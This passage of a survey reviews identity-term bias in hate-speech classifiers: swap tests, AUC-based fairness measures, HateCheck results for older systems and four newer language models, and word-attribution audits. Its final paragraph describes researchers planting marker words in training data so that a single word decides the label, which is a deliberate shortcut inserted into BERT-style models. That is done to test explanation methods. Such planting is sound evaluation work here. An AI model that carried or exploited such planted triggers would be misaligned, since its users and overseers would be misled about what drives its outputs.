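Developers first pretrain BERT to predict missing words in a huge general collection of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on labelled examples. Ramponi and Tonelli's masked model learned nothing about the word "jews" from the labelled examples, so when it classifies a real post containing the word, its only information about the word comes from BERT's pretraining.

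Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, used the Wikipedia comments from Dixon and colleagues to compare the influence of pretraining and fine-tuning. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, and compared its false positive rates across 50 identity terms. They measured bias from pretraining by having the model, before fine-tuning, complete sentences about a gay friend, a Muslim sibling and so on, and recording how negative the completions were. They measured bias in the labelled comments as the share of each term's mentions that were toxic.

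Both measures predicted false positives, but the count from the labelled comments predicted them better. A 10% increase in a term's toxic share went with a 6.3% increase in its false positive rate, while a large increase in negative completions (one standard deviation) went with a 3.7% increase. Adding random noise to the pretrained word representations changed the pattern of bias only modestly, and the largest biases, such as the one against "gay", didn't shrink.

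Changing the keyword counts does not necessarily remove the bias. After Steed and colleagues removed all mentions of the identity terms from the labelled comments, the pretrained model's bias across terms still had a correlation of 0.93 with the original pattern. Their pretrained model also rated the word "gay" as toxic when it was the entire text. They suspect that RoBERTa had learned from the web that people often use the word as an insult. A keyword table for a dataset like this one would have no row for "gay", so it would not show this bias.

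Without pretraining, removing all mentions did break the pattern, and the correlation with the original fell to 0.09. A few mentions were enough to bring the bias back. However, the networks without pretraining were much less accurate, averaging 67% against 94% with pretraining. A classifier that labeled every comment non-toxic would be about 90% accurate on data with Dixon's mix of labels, so a comparison with these networks is limited evidence.

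Dixon and colleagues reduced bias by changing the counts, whereas Steed and colleagues changed them with mostly no reduction. The two experiments used different networks, but they also changed the counts differently, since Dixon and colleagues added harmless examples and Steed and colleagues deleted mentions. Deleting mentions of a word gives a pretrained model no training signal to change its existing associations with that word. Harmless examples do, because the model makes errors on them during training and has to adjust. Neither experiment tested this explanation directly. Changing the counts also leaves the remaining sentences as they were, and balancing single words does not balance their combinations.

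Intervening during fine-tuning may work better than changing the pretrained representations. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* describes fine-tuning a model with a method that reduces bias, then fine-tuning it again on a new task. In experiments that included hate speech and toxicity detection, the resulting models were less biased than ones fine-tuned directly on the new task. Steed and colleagues see this as consistent with their own results, since in both cases fine-tuning can partly overwrite what the model learned before. Zhang and colleagues treat pretraining text as a separate source of bias, and their most effective remedy was also more fine-tuning. Training on nine hate-speech datasets at once raised average F1 from 75.3 to 84.0, while having the model predict hidden words in hateful sentences, which resembles pretraining, gave 74.6.

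### Datasets that put group names under every label

Some datasets reduce the link between group names and hate by design. A team led by Michael Wiegand built one in 2022 from tweets in which a group is the subject of a negative verb, as in "Muslims bungle everything". The tweets cover Jews, Muslims, women and gay people, and 57% are hateful. Every tweet names a group, so the mere presence of a group name can't separate hateful tweets from the rest.

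Parent, Georgiades and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Identity Hate Classification and Data Bias*, tested whether classifiers trained on these tweets would work on tweets with more varied sentences. They used three simple classifiers and no pretrained language models, because a language model might already have been trained on the test tweets.

| Classifier | F1, same dataset | F1, varied tweets | F1, varied tweets, after adding some to the training data |
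|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 74.3 | 53.2 | 64.5 |
| Random forest | 70.6 | 51.3 | 71.2 |
| Naive Bayes | 73.6 | 58.6 | 71.4 |

The varied tweets also attack groups that the original dataset doesn't cover, but this explains only part of the drop. On hate against the original groups, F1 scores were between 52 and 65, well below those on the original dataset. Parent and colleagues conclude that the search pattern biased the data. Scores recover in the last column, so the varied tweets were not simply harder, but other differences could contribute to the drop, since different annotators labelled the two sets using different definitions. Many of the varied tweets in the harmless class were abusive in ways unrelated to identity. When the researchers replaced these with non-abusive tweets, the scores of two of the three classifiers fell further.

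Another way to spread group names across labels is to copy each text and change the group. In *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025) started with 2,649 Dutch posts containing at least one of 85 group terms and used four methods to alter them, each producing between 15,000 and 49,000 copies. Two methods used a language model to rewrite the posts. A third replaced a term with others of the same category and grammatical type from a dictionary, and the fourth kept any replacement that a language model scored as at least as likely as the original. Each copy kept the original label. The team further fine-tuned a Dutch version of BERT on each set of copies.

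To test the results, they inserted every term into 34 short phrases such as "hug …" and "destroy …", and measured how much the predicted label changed when only the term changed. A score of 0 means the label never changed. On harmless phrases, the score fell from 0.36 to 0.011 or less with all four methods. On toxic phrases, it rose from 0.11 to between 0.20 and 0.32. After retraining, the models treated the groups almost identically in harmless phrases, but their labels for toxic phrases depended more than before on which group was named.

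The average over both kinds of phrase improved, from 0.24 to between 0.10 and 0.16, so an auditor who looked only at the average would have missed this. Accuracy also rose, from 75% to between 77% and 79%. Bauer and colleagues suggest that unrealistic copies, such as "coming out as young" in place of "coming out as female", added noise, and some copies broke Dutch grammar. They also note that some of the gain in accuracy may come from having more training data. Their experiment had no equivalent of Dixon's random control to rule that out.

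Larger models are also inconsistent on hateful text. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), changing only the identity term reversed the verdicts of four current language models on 0.9% to 10.5% of hateful templates.

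## Test sentences that differ only in the identity term

An identity-swap test is a set of sentences that are identical except for the identity term. A researcher writes a sentence, decides on its correct label, inserts the name of each group in turn and runs every version through the classifier. Because only the name changes, any difference in the results comes from it. While a keyword table describes the training comments, a swap test measures the finished classifier, including whatever it learned in pretraining. It also works on commercial systems whose training data are secret.

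Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, trained a toxicity classifier on Wikipedia comments. It gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. To summarise such differences, they averaged the change in score over the swapped versions of a sentence:

gap(x) = mean of | f(x) − f(x′) |

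Here f(x) is the score of the original sentence, and each x′ is the same sentence with another group's name. For short harmless comments from another forum, the average gap was 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A classifier with a gap of zero can still be unfair or inaccurate, because it can be wrong about every version of a sentence. Garg and colleagues also trained and tested a classifier with the identity terms masked. Its gap was zero, but it scored both of the sentences above at 0.61, so a site with a threshold of 0.5 would remove both. Comparing errors instead of scores avoids this problem but requires a correct label for each sentence.

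### Measures that don't need a threshold

Counting errors requires a threshold, and sites choose different ones. The AUC doesn't need a threshold, but calculating it within one group's sentences can hide bias. Dixon and colleagues illustrated this with invented scores for comments containing "tall", "average" or "short", where all the comments with "short" score much higher than the others. The AUC is 0.93 within each group, because the toxic comments with "short" still mostly score above the harmless ones with "short". The bias causes ranking errors only when harmless comments with "short" are compared with toxic comments containing "tall" or "average".

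Their solution was pinned AUC, which is the AUC calculated on a mixture of the sentences containing a term and an equally large random sample of the whole test set. In the invented example, pinned AUC is 0.79 for "short" and 0.84 for the other two words.

Take a smaller invented case, with 400 sentences containing "gay" and 400 containing other groups' names, which serve as the random sample. The classifier gives them these scores:

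| Sentences | Harmless | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| With other names | 100 at 0.1, 100 at 0.3 | 100 at 0.6, 100 at 0.8 |
| With "gay" | 100 at 0.5, 100 at 0.7 | 100 at 0.9, 100 at 0.95 |

There are 400 × 400 = 160,000 ways to pair a harmless sentence with a toxic one. The classifier puts a pair in the wrong order only when a harmless sentence with "gay" scores 0.7 and a toxic sentence about another group scores 0.6. This happens in 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs, so pinned AUC is 150,000/160,000, or about 0.94.

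If we delete half of the harmless sentences with "gay" at random, pinned AUC rises to 0.96, although the classifier hasn't changed. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), several of whom had introduced pinned AUC, explain why in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*. Pinned AUC is an average of four AUCs, weighted by how many pairs each one covers, so deleting harmless sentences with "gay" gives less weight to the pairs where the classifier makes errors. When the researchers did the same with real scores from an early version of Perspective, pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91. The toxic share of real comments nearly always varies between groups, so the measure is unreliable outside balanced template sets.

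In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), Borkan, Dixon and colleagues then proposed reporting the component AUCs separately. They call the sentences with the identity term the subgroup and the rest the background, and they use "positive" to mean toxic. The table applies the measures to the invented case.

| Measure | Harmless sentences | Toxic sentences | All sentences | After the deletion |
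|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | with "gay" | with "gay" | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | with "gay" | with other names | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | with other names | with "gay" | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pinned AUC | both | both | 0.94 | 0.96 |

A low BPSN AUC means harmless sentences about the group score as high as toxic sentences about other people, which leads to false positives. A low BNSP AUC means toxic sentences about the group score as low as harmless sentences about others, which leads to false negatives. A low subgroup AUC means the classifier poorly separates toxic from harmless sentences about the group.

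None of the three detects a shift in scores that is too small to rank harmless sentences above toxic ones. To detect such shifts, Borkan and colleagues added the average equality gap, calculated separately for harmless and toxic sentences. It is 0.5 minus the chance that a random background sentence outscores a random subgroup sentence. Zero means no shift, and 0.5 means that the subgroup sentences always score higher, as they do in the invented case. In one of their simulations, a small upward shift left the BPSN AUC at 0.99 but gave an average equality gap of 0.42.

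### Two versions of Google's toxicity model

The same paper applies these measures to two versions of Perspective's toxicity model, TOXICITY@1 and TOXICITY@6. Between the two versions, Jigsaw added harmless training comments containing the most skewed identity terms, as Dixon and colleagues had done. The table shows some of the results on the template sentences from that earlier experiment, with the average equality gap for harmless sentences in the last two columns.

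| Term | BPSN AUC, version 1 | BPSN AUC, version 6 | Gap, version 1 | Gap, version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| straight | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.26 | −0.17 |

In the first version, a harmless sentence with "homosexual" scored higher than a toxic sentence about another group more than half the time. Most of these errors were gone by version 6, but scores still differed between terms. The gap for "gay" barely changed, so a harmless sentence with "gay" still scored higher than a harmless sentence with another term about 97% of the time. The subgroup AUC was at least 0.98 for every term in the table in both versions, so an auditor who tested each group separately would have found almost nothing wrong.

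The researchers also tested the models on CivilComments, where human raters had marked which groups were mentioned in 450,000 of the comments. The scores were lower and more uneven than on the templates, although the same groups did worst. On comments under 100 characters, version 6 scored better for most groups, but over comments of all lengths the scores had changed much less. Most of the harmless examples Jigsaw had added were short, because the counts were most skewed among short comments. The first model's bias was also largest in short comments, so in this case the counts correctly predicted where the bias would be. Jigsaw had added no examples for the groups whose scores did not improve, such as Black and Asian people.

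These results are now mostly of historical interest. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day of service.

### HateCheck

Template sentences such as "I hate all …" test little beyond the presence of a name. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote a more varied English set, *HateCheck*. They reviewed earlier research, interviewed 21 employees of 16 organisations that deal with online hate, chose 29 abilities that a classifier should have, and wrote a test for each. Eighteen of the tests contain hateful sentences, including threats, slurs and deliberate misspellings. The other eleven contain harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants" to match "I hate immigrants".

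Most of the sentences come from templates with a slot for one of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five annotators judged each sentence. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the team discarded the sentence and all others from the same template. That left 3,728 cases, 69% of them hateful.

The team tested four systems around the end of 2020. Two were BERT models, one trained on the 2017 tweets that Davidson and others labelled and the other on a 2018 Twitter dataset. The other two were commercial products, Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. The table gives the percentage of cases each system got right.

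| Test | BERT, 2017 tweets | BERT, 2018 tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hateful cases | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| All harmless cases | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |
| Neutral statements ("I live with two …") | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Positive statements ("I love …") | 21.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 100.0 |
| Slurs used as insults | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Reclaimed slurs | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
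| Negated hate ("No … deserves to die") | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Posts that quote hate to condemn it | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |

SiftNinja labelled nearly everything harmless, so its high scores on the harmless tests mean little. The other three misclassified most harmless sentences that contain hateful wording. Perspective got almost every negated sentence wrong, although their meaning is obvious to a reader.

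Reclaimed slurs are slurs that members of the targeted group use among themselves without hostility. All four systems did badly on these, and the results depended heavily on the word. The BERT model trained on 2017 tweets accepted 17 of 19 friendly uses of the n-word but none of the reclaimed uses of three words for gay people. The other BERT model rejected all 19 uses of the n-word and accepted 11 of 15 uses of "queer". These figures are rough because each word had fewer than 20 sentences, but the contrast suggests that each model had learned a separate rule for each slur.

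The templates produce 421 sentences for each group, so the groups can be compared directly. Perspective's accuracy was similar for all seven groups, between 79.6% and 80.8%, although it misclassified more than half of HateCheck's harmless cases. The BERT model trained on 2017 tweets got about 70% right for most groups but only 34.9% for women. Only 96 of the 421 sentences about women are harmless, so at least 178 of the model's 274 errors on them were hateful sentences it missed, more than half of the 325 hateful sentences about women.

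The training labels are a likely reason. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, asked annotators to choose between hate speech, offensive language and neither. The annotators tended to treat racist and homophobic words as hateful and sexist words as only offensive. To get a yes-or-no label for training, Röttger and colleagues merged "offensive" with "neither", so most sexist abuse in the training data was labelled non-hateful.

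The BERT model trained on 2018 tweets was weaker on a different group, disabled people, with 37.1% right. Because the two models share a design, Röttger and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. They note that testing outputs gives only indirect evidence about causes, because the design might also be unable to represent some distinctions.

### Four language models and 421 templates

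*Same Sentence, Different Construct*, by Wenchang Wang and Yue Song, reports a September 2026 test of HateCheck on four newer systems, DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. These general-purpose language models can follow a written instruction without training on hate-speech labels. The prompt asked for a label, a confidence score and a brief reason. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on hateful cases and on harmless ones, was above 0.95 for all four. The best system in the original test, Perspective, reached 0.69. HateCheck has been public for years, so the newer models' training data may include some of its sentences.

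By the usual standard, all four would qualify for use. Wang and Song then looked at the 421 templates that exist for all seven groups, 325 of them hateful and 96 harmless, and calculated each group's excess error:

Δ(g) = (1/|T|) · Σₜ [ e(t, g) − (1/6) · Σ e(t, h) ]

T is the set of templates, and e(t, g) is 1 if the model mislabels template t when it names group g, and 0 otherwise. The inner sum covers the six other groups, h. If the model misses a hateful template only when it names women, that template adds 1 to the sum for women and −1/6 to the sum for each other group. A template that the model gets wrong for every group adds nothing, so hard sentences don't count against any group.

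The table gives the results for hateful sentences about women, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Hateful templates whose label depends on the group | Excess misses, women (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Hy4 | 10.5% | 8.3 (5.4 to 11.2) |
| DeepSeek | 6.2% | 4.4 (2.3 to 6.6) |
| GLM | 2.2% | 1.6 (0.4 to 3.1) |
| MiniMax | 0.9% | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.5) |

Hy4 missed 32 of the 325 hateful sentences about women, or about 10%, but on average only about 1.5% of the same sentences about other groups, a gap of 8.3 points. The misses included blunt sentences such as "Women are just so sickening." Hy4 tended to miss both a sentence and its misspelled version, which suggests a stable rule rather than random error. The only other clear gap in misses was also Hy4's, at 2.9 points for immigrants.

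#### The reasons that the models gave

Wang and Song then compared the reasons each model gave for different versions of the same template. When Hy4, DeepSeek or GLM missed a hateful sentence about women, 56% to 73% of the reasons were that the sentence didn't target a group or was a personal matter. When the same templates named other groups, at most 7% of the reasons were of this kind, and 69% to 85% mentioned the group's protected status.

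For example, Hy4 labelled "I really can't stand women like you" harmless because it showed "personal dislike toward a specific individual based on gender", but labelled the same sentence about trans people hateful because it expressed aversion to them "as a group". This contrast appeared in 22 of the 30 templates that Hy4 missed for women but not for other groups, and in 9 of 16 such templates for DeepSeek and 4 of 6 for GLM.

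A model's explanation is not a reliable account of how it reached its answer. Wang and Song treat the reasons only as stated criteria. A program identified the two kinds of reason by searching for set phrases, so it may have misclassified some.

Part of the gap may also come from English usage. In "I really am just going to murder that woman", which GLM missed, "that woman" is the ordinary way to refer to one person. "That trans person" draws attention to the group, so the same threat with that phrase is easier to read as an attack on the group. The same could apply to "women like you". But usage can't explain why Hy4 missed general statements about women. HateCheck's annotators had also agreed that the sentences were hateful.

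Hy4 and DeepSeek might have been using a narrower definition of hate speech. To check, Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition, which lists sex among the protected characteristics, to the prompt. The excess for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek. Both changes could be due to chance, so the definition may have helped slightly, but it did not eliminate the excess. DeepSeek still labelled the murder threat harmless for women and hateful for the other six groups.

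The definition made Hy4 worse for immigrants, raising its excess misses from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The definition lists national or ethnic origin but not immigration status. Hy4 missed 13 sentences that it had caught before, and its stated reason was that immigrants were not on the list. Anyone who lists protected groups in a moderation prompt should therefore expect a model to treat unlisted groups as unprotected, even if it doesn't protect every group on the list.

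#### False positives

An ordinary comparison of error rates also overstated the differences in false positives between groups, because HateCheck doesn't test every group on the same kinds of sentences. GLM flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But eight of its 13 false positives for Black people were reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. On the 96 harmless templates that exist for all seven groups, the excess for Black people was 3.6 percentage points, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8. Most of the other false-positive gaps were close to zero after the same matching.

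The raw gap therefore mainly reflected which sentences the test contained. The same problem affects real comments, because people write different things about different groups. The classifier's errors are still harmful, since people who use reclaimed slurs would lose their posts.

Some errors were disagreements about what counts as hate speech. All four models mislabelled the same 26 HateCheck cases, but only about three shared errors would be expected if the models' errors were independent. Twenty-four of the 26 were attacks on individuals or on groups that HateCheck doesn't count as protected, such as "You are human garbage." HateCheck labels these attacks non-hateful, while the models labelled them hateful, as many readers might.

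Wang and Song see the gap for women, first measured on BERT models, as a structural weakness that has persisted across very different designs. Their evidence only partly supports this, since MiniMax had almost no gap and GLM a small one, so current models can avoid it. All four models come from Chinese companies, and the results may not hold for other models.

### False positives and misses

When a group name is over-represented in hateful comments, an auditor expects false positives. That prediction was right for "gay" in the early Wikipedia classifiers. For women in HateCheck, the main errors were false negatives, and a list of the top words under "hate" would give little warning of them. In the 2017 tweets, for example, the insults aimed at women were mostly in the "offensive" class. The problem is the shortage of such words in the hateful class, which an auditor scanning that class for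 group names could easily miss. For a general-purpose language model, there may be no labelled dataset to count.

Other tests have found errors in both directions. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports that five commercial systems missed implicit hate and also flagged too much harmless content about several minorities. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) found that most detectors wrongly flagged machine-written text about gay people. One classifier can make both kinds of error. The BERT model trained on 2017 tweets flagged about four in five neutral statements about groups in general but missed most of the hate against women. An average over both kinds of error, or over all groups, can hide these failures. An audit needs to report the error rates for hateful and harmless sentences separately for each group. BPSN and BNSP AUC make the same separation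 for classifier scores.

### Where swapping stops working

HateCheck's sentences average about nine words. They come with no thread or image and contain hardly any irony. Röttger and colleagues warn that passing a test shows only that a classifier lacks one particular weakness. Borkan's results also suggest that templates overstate a classifier's performance, since both versions of Perspective did worse on real comments.

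The results also depend on which groups the test includes. HateCheck has no sentences about Jews, and a classifier that treats HateCheck's seven groups equally may treat others differently. Garg and colleagues measured this by training a classifier to score a sentence similarly when its identity term was swapped, using 35 terms. At the strongest setting, the score gap on harmless comments fell from 0.140 to 0.002 for those terms, but only from 0.091 to 0.076 for terms left out of training. If a developer trains on the same terms that an auditor tests, the classifier will look much less biased than it is.

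Researchers can add more identity terms to the test. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes compared seven moderation systems on 1.3 million synthetic sentences about 125 groups, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech*. Some test cases are hard to translate. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten languages, leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of the languages have no direct equivalents.

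The most basic problem is that a swap can change the meaning of a sentence, and with it the correct label. "That's so gay" is a common insult, but "That's so straight" is not. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals and argue that a classifier should not have to score them equally. They checked 83 toxic comments that their ordinary classifier had caught and the most strongly equalised one had missed. In 27 of them, swapping the identity term would have changed how toxic the comment was, so the equalised classifier had learned to ignore information relevant to the correct label.

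To filter out these pairs, *Fair Hate Speech Detection through Evaluation of Social Group Counterfactuals* (2020) uses GPT-2, an early language model, to compare how likely the original and swapped sentences are. A large difference suggests that the sentence relies on a stereotype about one group, so the method doesn't require the classifier to score the two sentences equally. GPT-2 learned from web text, so the filter may reproduce assumptions in that text about which groups belong in which sentences.

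Swapping words in real comments is harder still. Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, replaced words about Islam with Christian equivalents in 200 harmless comments. Human raters accepted 84.5% of the results as fluent, similar in meaning and free of references to Islam. For comments about transgender people, they accepted only 35%, though that sample had just 20 comments. One reason is that people rarely name the majority group. "Cisgender athletes" still refers to the debate about transgender athletes, while a neutral comment would just mention "athletes". The team found its swap words by counting which words were frequent in comments about each group, then removing those that were only associated with it, such as "surgery". A keyword count is a reasonable way to start such a list, but someone has to edit it.

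Fryer and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the comments about Islam to remove the topic, using any replacement that fitted. Perspective's toxicity scores fell by an average of 0.15 for the acceptable rewrites and 0.08 for the Christian swaps. The comparison is rough because the two sets of acceptable comments differed. One possible explanation is that Perspective gave higher scores to comments about any religion. If so, a test that only replaces one religion with another would underestimate the bias, because the classifier makes a similar mistake about both.

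## Explanations of which words a trained classifier uses

Word attribution takes a text that the classifier has scored and assigns each word a share of the decision. An auditor can then look for group names among the words with the largest shares. An identity-swap test can show that a group name changes a score, but someone has to choose the names to test. Reading attributions resembles reading a keyword table, but the numbers come from the trained model instead of the labels.

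### Three ways to credit a word

In a classifier that adds up word weights, the weights are the explanation. Deleting a word changes the sum by that word's weight times its value, regardless of the other words in the text. In a neural network, a word such as "gay" has no fixed contribution, because its effect depends on the words around it.

The most direct substitute is to delete a word, run the classifier again and record how far the score falls. Suppose a neural classifier gives the harmless sentence "Gay Muslims met for lunch" a score of 0.90. With invented scores, the removal method might give this:

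| Word removed | Remaining text | Score | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | Muslims met for lunch | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Muslims | Gay met for lunch | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| met | Gay Muslims for lunch | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| for | Gay Muslims met lunch | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| lunch | Gay Muslims met for | 0.93 | −0.03 |

Deleting words one at a time can hide their effect. In this table, no single deletion changes the score much. But if "met for lunch", with both names deleted, scored 0.05, that would show that either name alone is enough to keep the score high.

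Shapley values, which come from a method in game theory for dividing a team's winnings, avoid this by averaging a word's effect over every set of other words that could be present:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of words, S is a set of words that leaves out word i, and v is the classifier's score when only the words in the brackets are present. To keep the example short, only "gay" and "Muslims" can be absent. Adding "gay" to "met for lunch" raises the score by 0.80, and adding it to "Muslims met for lunch" raises it by 0.10, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.45. For "Muslims" the increases are 0.75 and 0.05, which average 0.40. The two values add up to 0.85, the difference between the score with both words (0.90) and the score with neither (0.05).

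A 20-word text has more than a million subsets of words, so programs such as SHAP use approximations. LIME, another common program, deletes random words from many copies of one text and fits a small linear model to the classifier's scores for those copies.

Deleting a word can also leave an ungrammatical sentence, such as "Gay met for lunch", and a classifier may respond to the odd grammar as well as to the missing word. Balkır and colleagues had a language model fill the gaps for this reason.

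### Penalising reliance on identity terms

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, used attribution to find a bias and then to reduce it through training. Their main dataset came from Gab, a social network popular with the far right, and had 24,353 training posts, 2,027 of them hateful. They fitted a linear word-count model to these posts and picked 25 identity words from its strongest features, including "muslim", "women", "black" and "africans".

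They then fine-tuned BERT and measured each word's importance with a removal method called sampling and occlusion:

φ(w) = average of [ s(x) − s(x without w) ]

Here s(x) is the model's raw score for hate minus its raw score for non-hate. The average covers many versions of the text in which a language model has replaced the words near w. A word that raises the score whatever its neighbours are gets a higher value than one that does so only in a particular phrase.

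BERT's 20 most important words included five of the 25 identity words, many slurs, and the words "nitrous", "nihon" and "niro". Those last three start with the same two letters as the racial slur at the top of the list. BERT splits uncommon words into fragments, so it had probably learned to treat a fragment as a sign of hate. A keyword table of whole words would not reveal this.

To reduce the reliance on identity words, Kennedy and colleagues added a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

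loss = ordinary loss + α · Σ φ(w)²

The sum covers the listed words in a text, and α sets the strength of the penalty. To count false positives, the researchers collected 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contained the 25 words in balanced numbers. They assumed that none of the articles was hateful, apart from quotations. The table gives averages over ten training runs.

| Training method | F1, Gab posts | Share of hateful Gab posts caught | Articles wrongly flagged |
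|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 67.9 | 66.8% | 22.2% |
| Identity words deleted | 63.4 | 60.1% | 10.2% |
| Weak penalty (α = 0.1) | 69.5 | 69.0% | 16.8% |
| Strong penalty (α = 1) | 66.7 | 69.4% | 9.9% |

Applying the strong penalty and deleting the words each cut false positives by more than half, but the model trained without the words missed more hate. For a model trained on the Stormfront sentences, with a ten-word list, the strong penalty lowered the share of articles wrongly flagged from 7.7% to 4.6%.

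After training with the penalty, "muslim" fell 1,855 places in the importance ranking and "poisoned" rose 357. The fall is weak evidence of success, because the penalty directly pushed the word's importance score towards zero. The news articles are a better test, although they contain the same words the penalty targeted. Garg and colleagues found that equalising scores for some identity terms did little for terms left out of training, and the same could be true here.

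Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, repeated the experiments and found smaller gains. On the Gab data, the weak penalty reduced the share of articles wrongly flagged from 29.5% to 25.4%. On Stormfront, the share was 9.1% with the strong penalty and 8.1% without it, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Their Gab comparison used only the weak penalty, so it doesn't test the largest improvement in the original paper.

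### A final layer small enough to read

The last step of a BERT classifier is itself linear, multiplying several hundred internal features by weights and adding up the results. These weights are hard for an auditor to interpret because there are so many of them and the features have no names. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) keeps the rest of the network and refits this last layer with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero.

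Refitting the layer lowered the accuracy of Toxic-BERT, a toxicity classifier, only from 83.3% to 82.5% on a test set where half the comments were toxic. With just its five strongest features, the refitted layer still reached 82.3%, while the original layer reached 55.4% with its own top five. Looking only at the original layer's strongest features would therefore have given a misleading picture of the model.

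To find out what each feature responded to, Wong and colleagues ran LIME on all the validation comments, averaged the results for each word and showed the top 30 words as a word cloud. Identity words made up 27% of the words in the clouds for features that signalled toxicity. In the original layer they made up only 7.5%, even across the ten strongest features, although researchers already knew the model was biased.

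The team then examined Debiased-BERT, which its developers had trained to reduce this bias. Identity words no longer stood out as evidence of toxicity, and they made up 43% of the words in the word clouds for features that signalled harmlessness.

Wong and colleagues checked this by adding "christianity" to the end of toxic comments that the model had correctly flagged. The refitted model then labelled 74.4% of them harmless, and the model with its original last layer did the same for 62.2%. Comments such as "Jeez Ed, you seem like a christianity" make no sense, so the test doesn't measure how often this would happen in practice. The paper's three examples also start just above the 0.5 threshold and fall by at most 0.06, so they don't show whether the word would change the label of a comment that scored 0.9. The test is still direct evidence that the debiased model had learned the opposite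 shortcut, and that abuse that names a group could get past it.

Newer detectors still flag harmless texts about identity groups. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* reports that Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, so about 15% of these flags were correct.

### Where one number per word is not enough

An attribution score can mean that the prediction would change without the word (necessity) or that the word would produce the prediction in almost any sentence (sufficiency). Balkır and colleagues measured the two separately. They illustrated the difference with a BERT model trained on the hate labels of the 2018 Twitter data, which flagged both "These women disgust me so much" and the same sentence about Muslims.

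| Word | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| "women" | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| "disgust", in the sentence about women | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| "Muslims" | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "disgust", in the sentence about Muslims | 0.20 | 0.33 |

The model's hate-speech prediction depended on both the group name and the hostile verb when the group was women, but the name alone was enough when the group was Muslims, and replacing "disgust" rarely changed the prediction.

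The researchers also calculated average SHAP and LIME values for the group names in openly hateful test sentences and compared them with how often each classifier flagged neutral or positive sentences about the same group. The table gives five of the twelve combinations.

| Training labels | Group | SHAP | LIME | Sufficiency | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse, Twitter 2018 | Muslims | 0.39 | 0.042 | 0.82 | 78% |
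| Abuse, Twitter 2017 | Muslims | 0.37 | −0.032 | 0.41 | 22% |
| Hate, Twitter 2017 | Muslims | 0.89 | −0.002 | 0.74 | 78% |
| Hate, Twitter 2017 | women | 0.01 | −0.021 | 0.21 | 2% |
| Hate, Reddit 2021 | women | 0.89 | 0.012 | 0.71 | 36% |

The first two classifiers have almost the same SHAP value for "Muslims", but one wrongly flagged more than three times as many harmless sentences as the other. The third classifier wrongly flagged 78% of the harmless sentences, even though LIME gave "Muslims" slightly negative importance in it.

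SHAP was still informative. Across all twelve combinations, its correlation with the share of harmless sentences flagged was 0.76, compared with about 0.6 for LIME and 0.95 for sufficiency. Sufficiency has a built-in advantage because placing a group's name among harmless replacement words is close to a direct test for false positives. The comparison also covers only two groups, and much of the correlation comes from the difference between them.

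### Planting a shortcut to test the explanations

Usually nobody knows which words a neural network relies on, so there is nothing to check an attribution method against. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) created examples where the deciding word was known. They added 20% more examples to three English datasets, one of them Wikipedia comments with toxicity labels. Each added example was a real text with an invented marker word inserted, and the marker alone decided the label.

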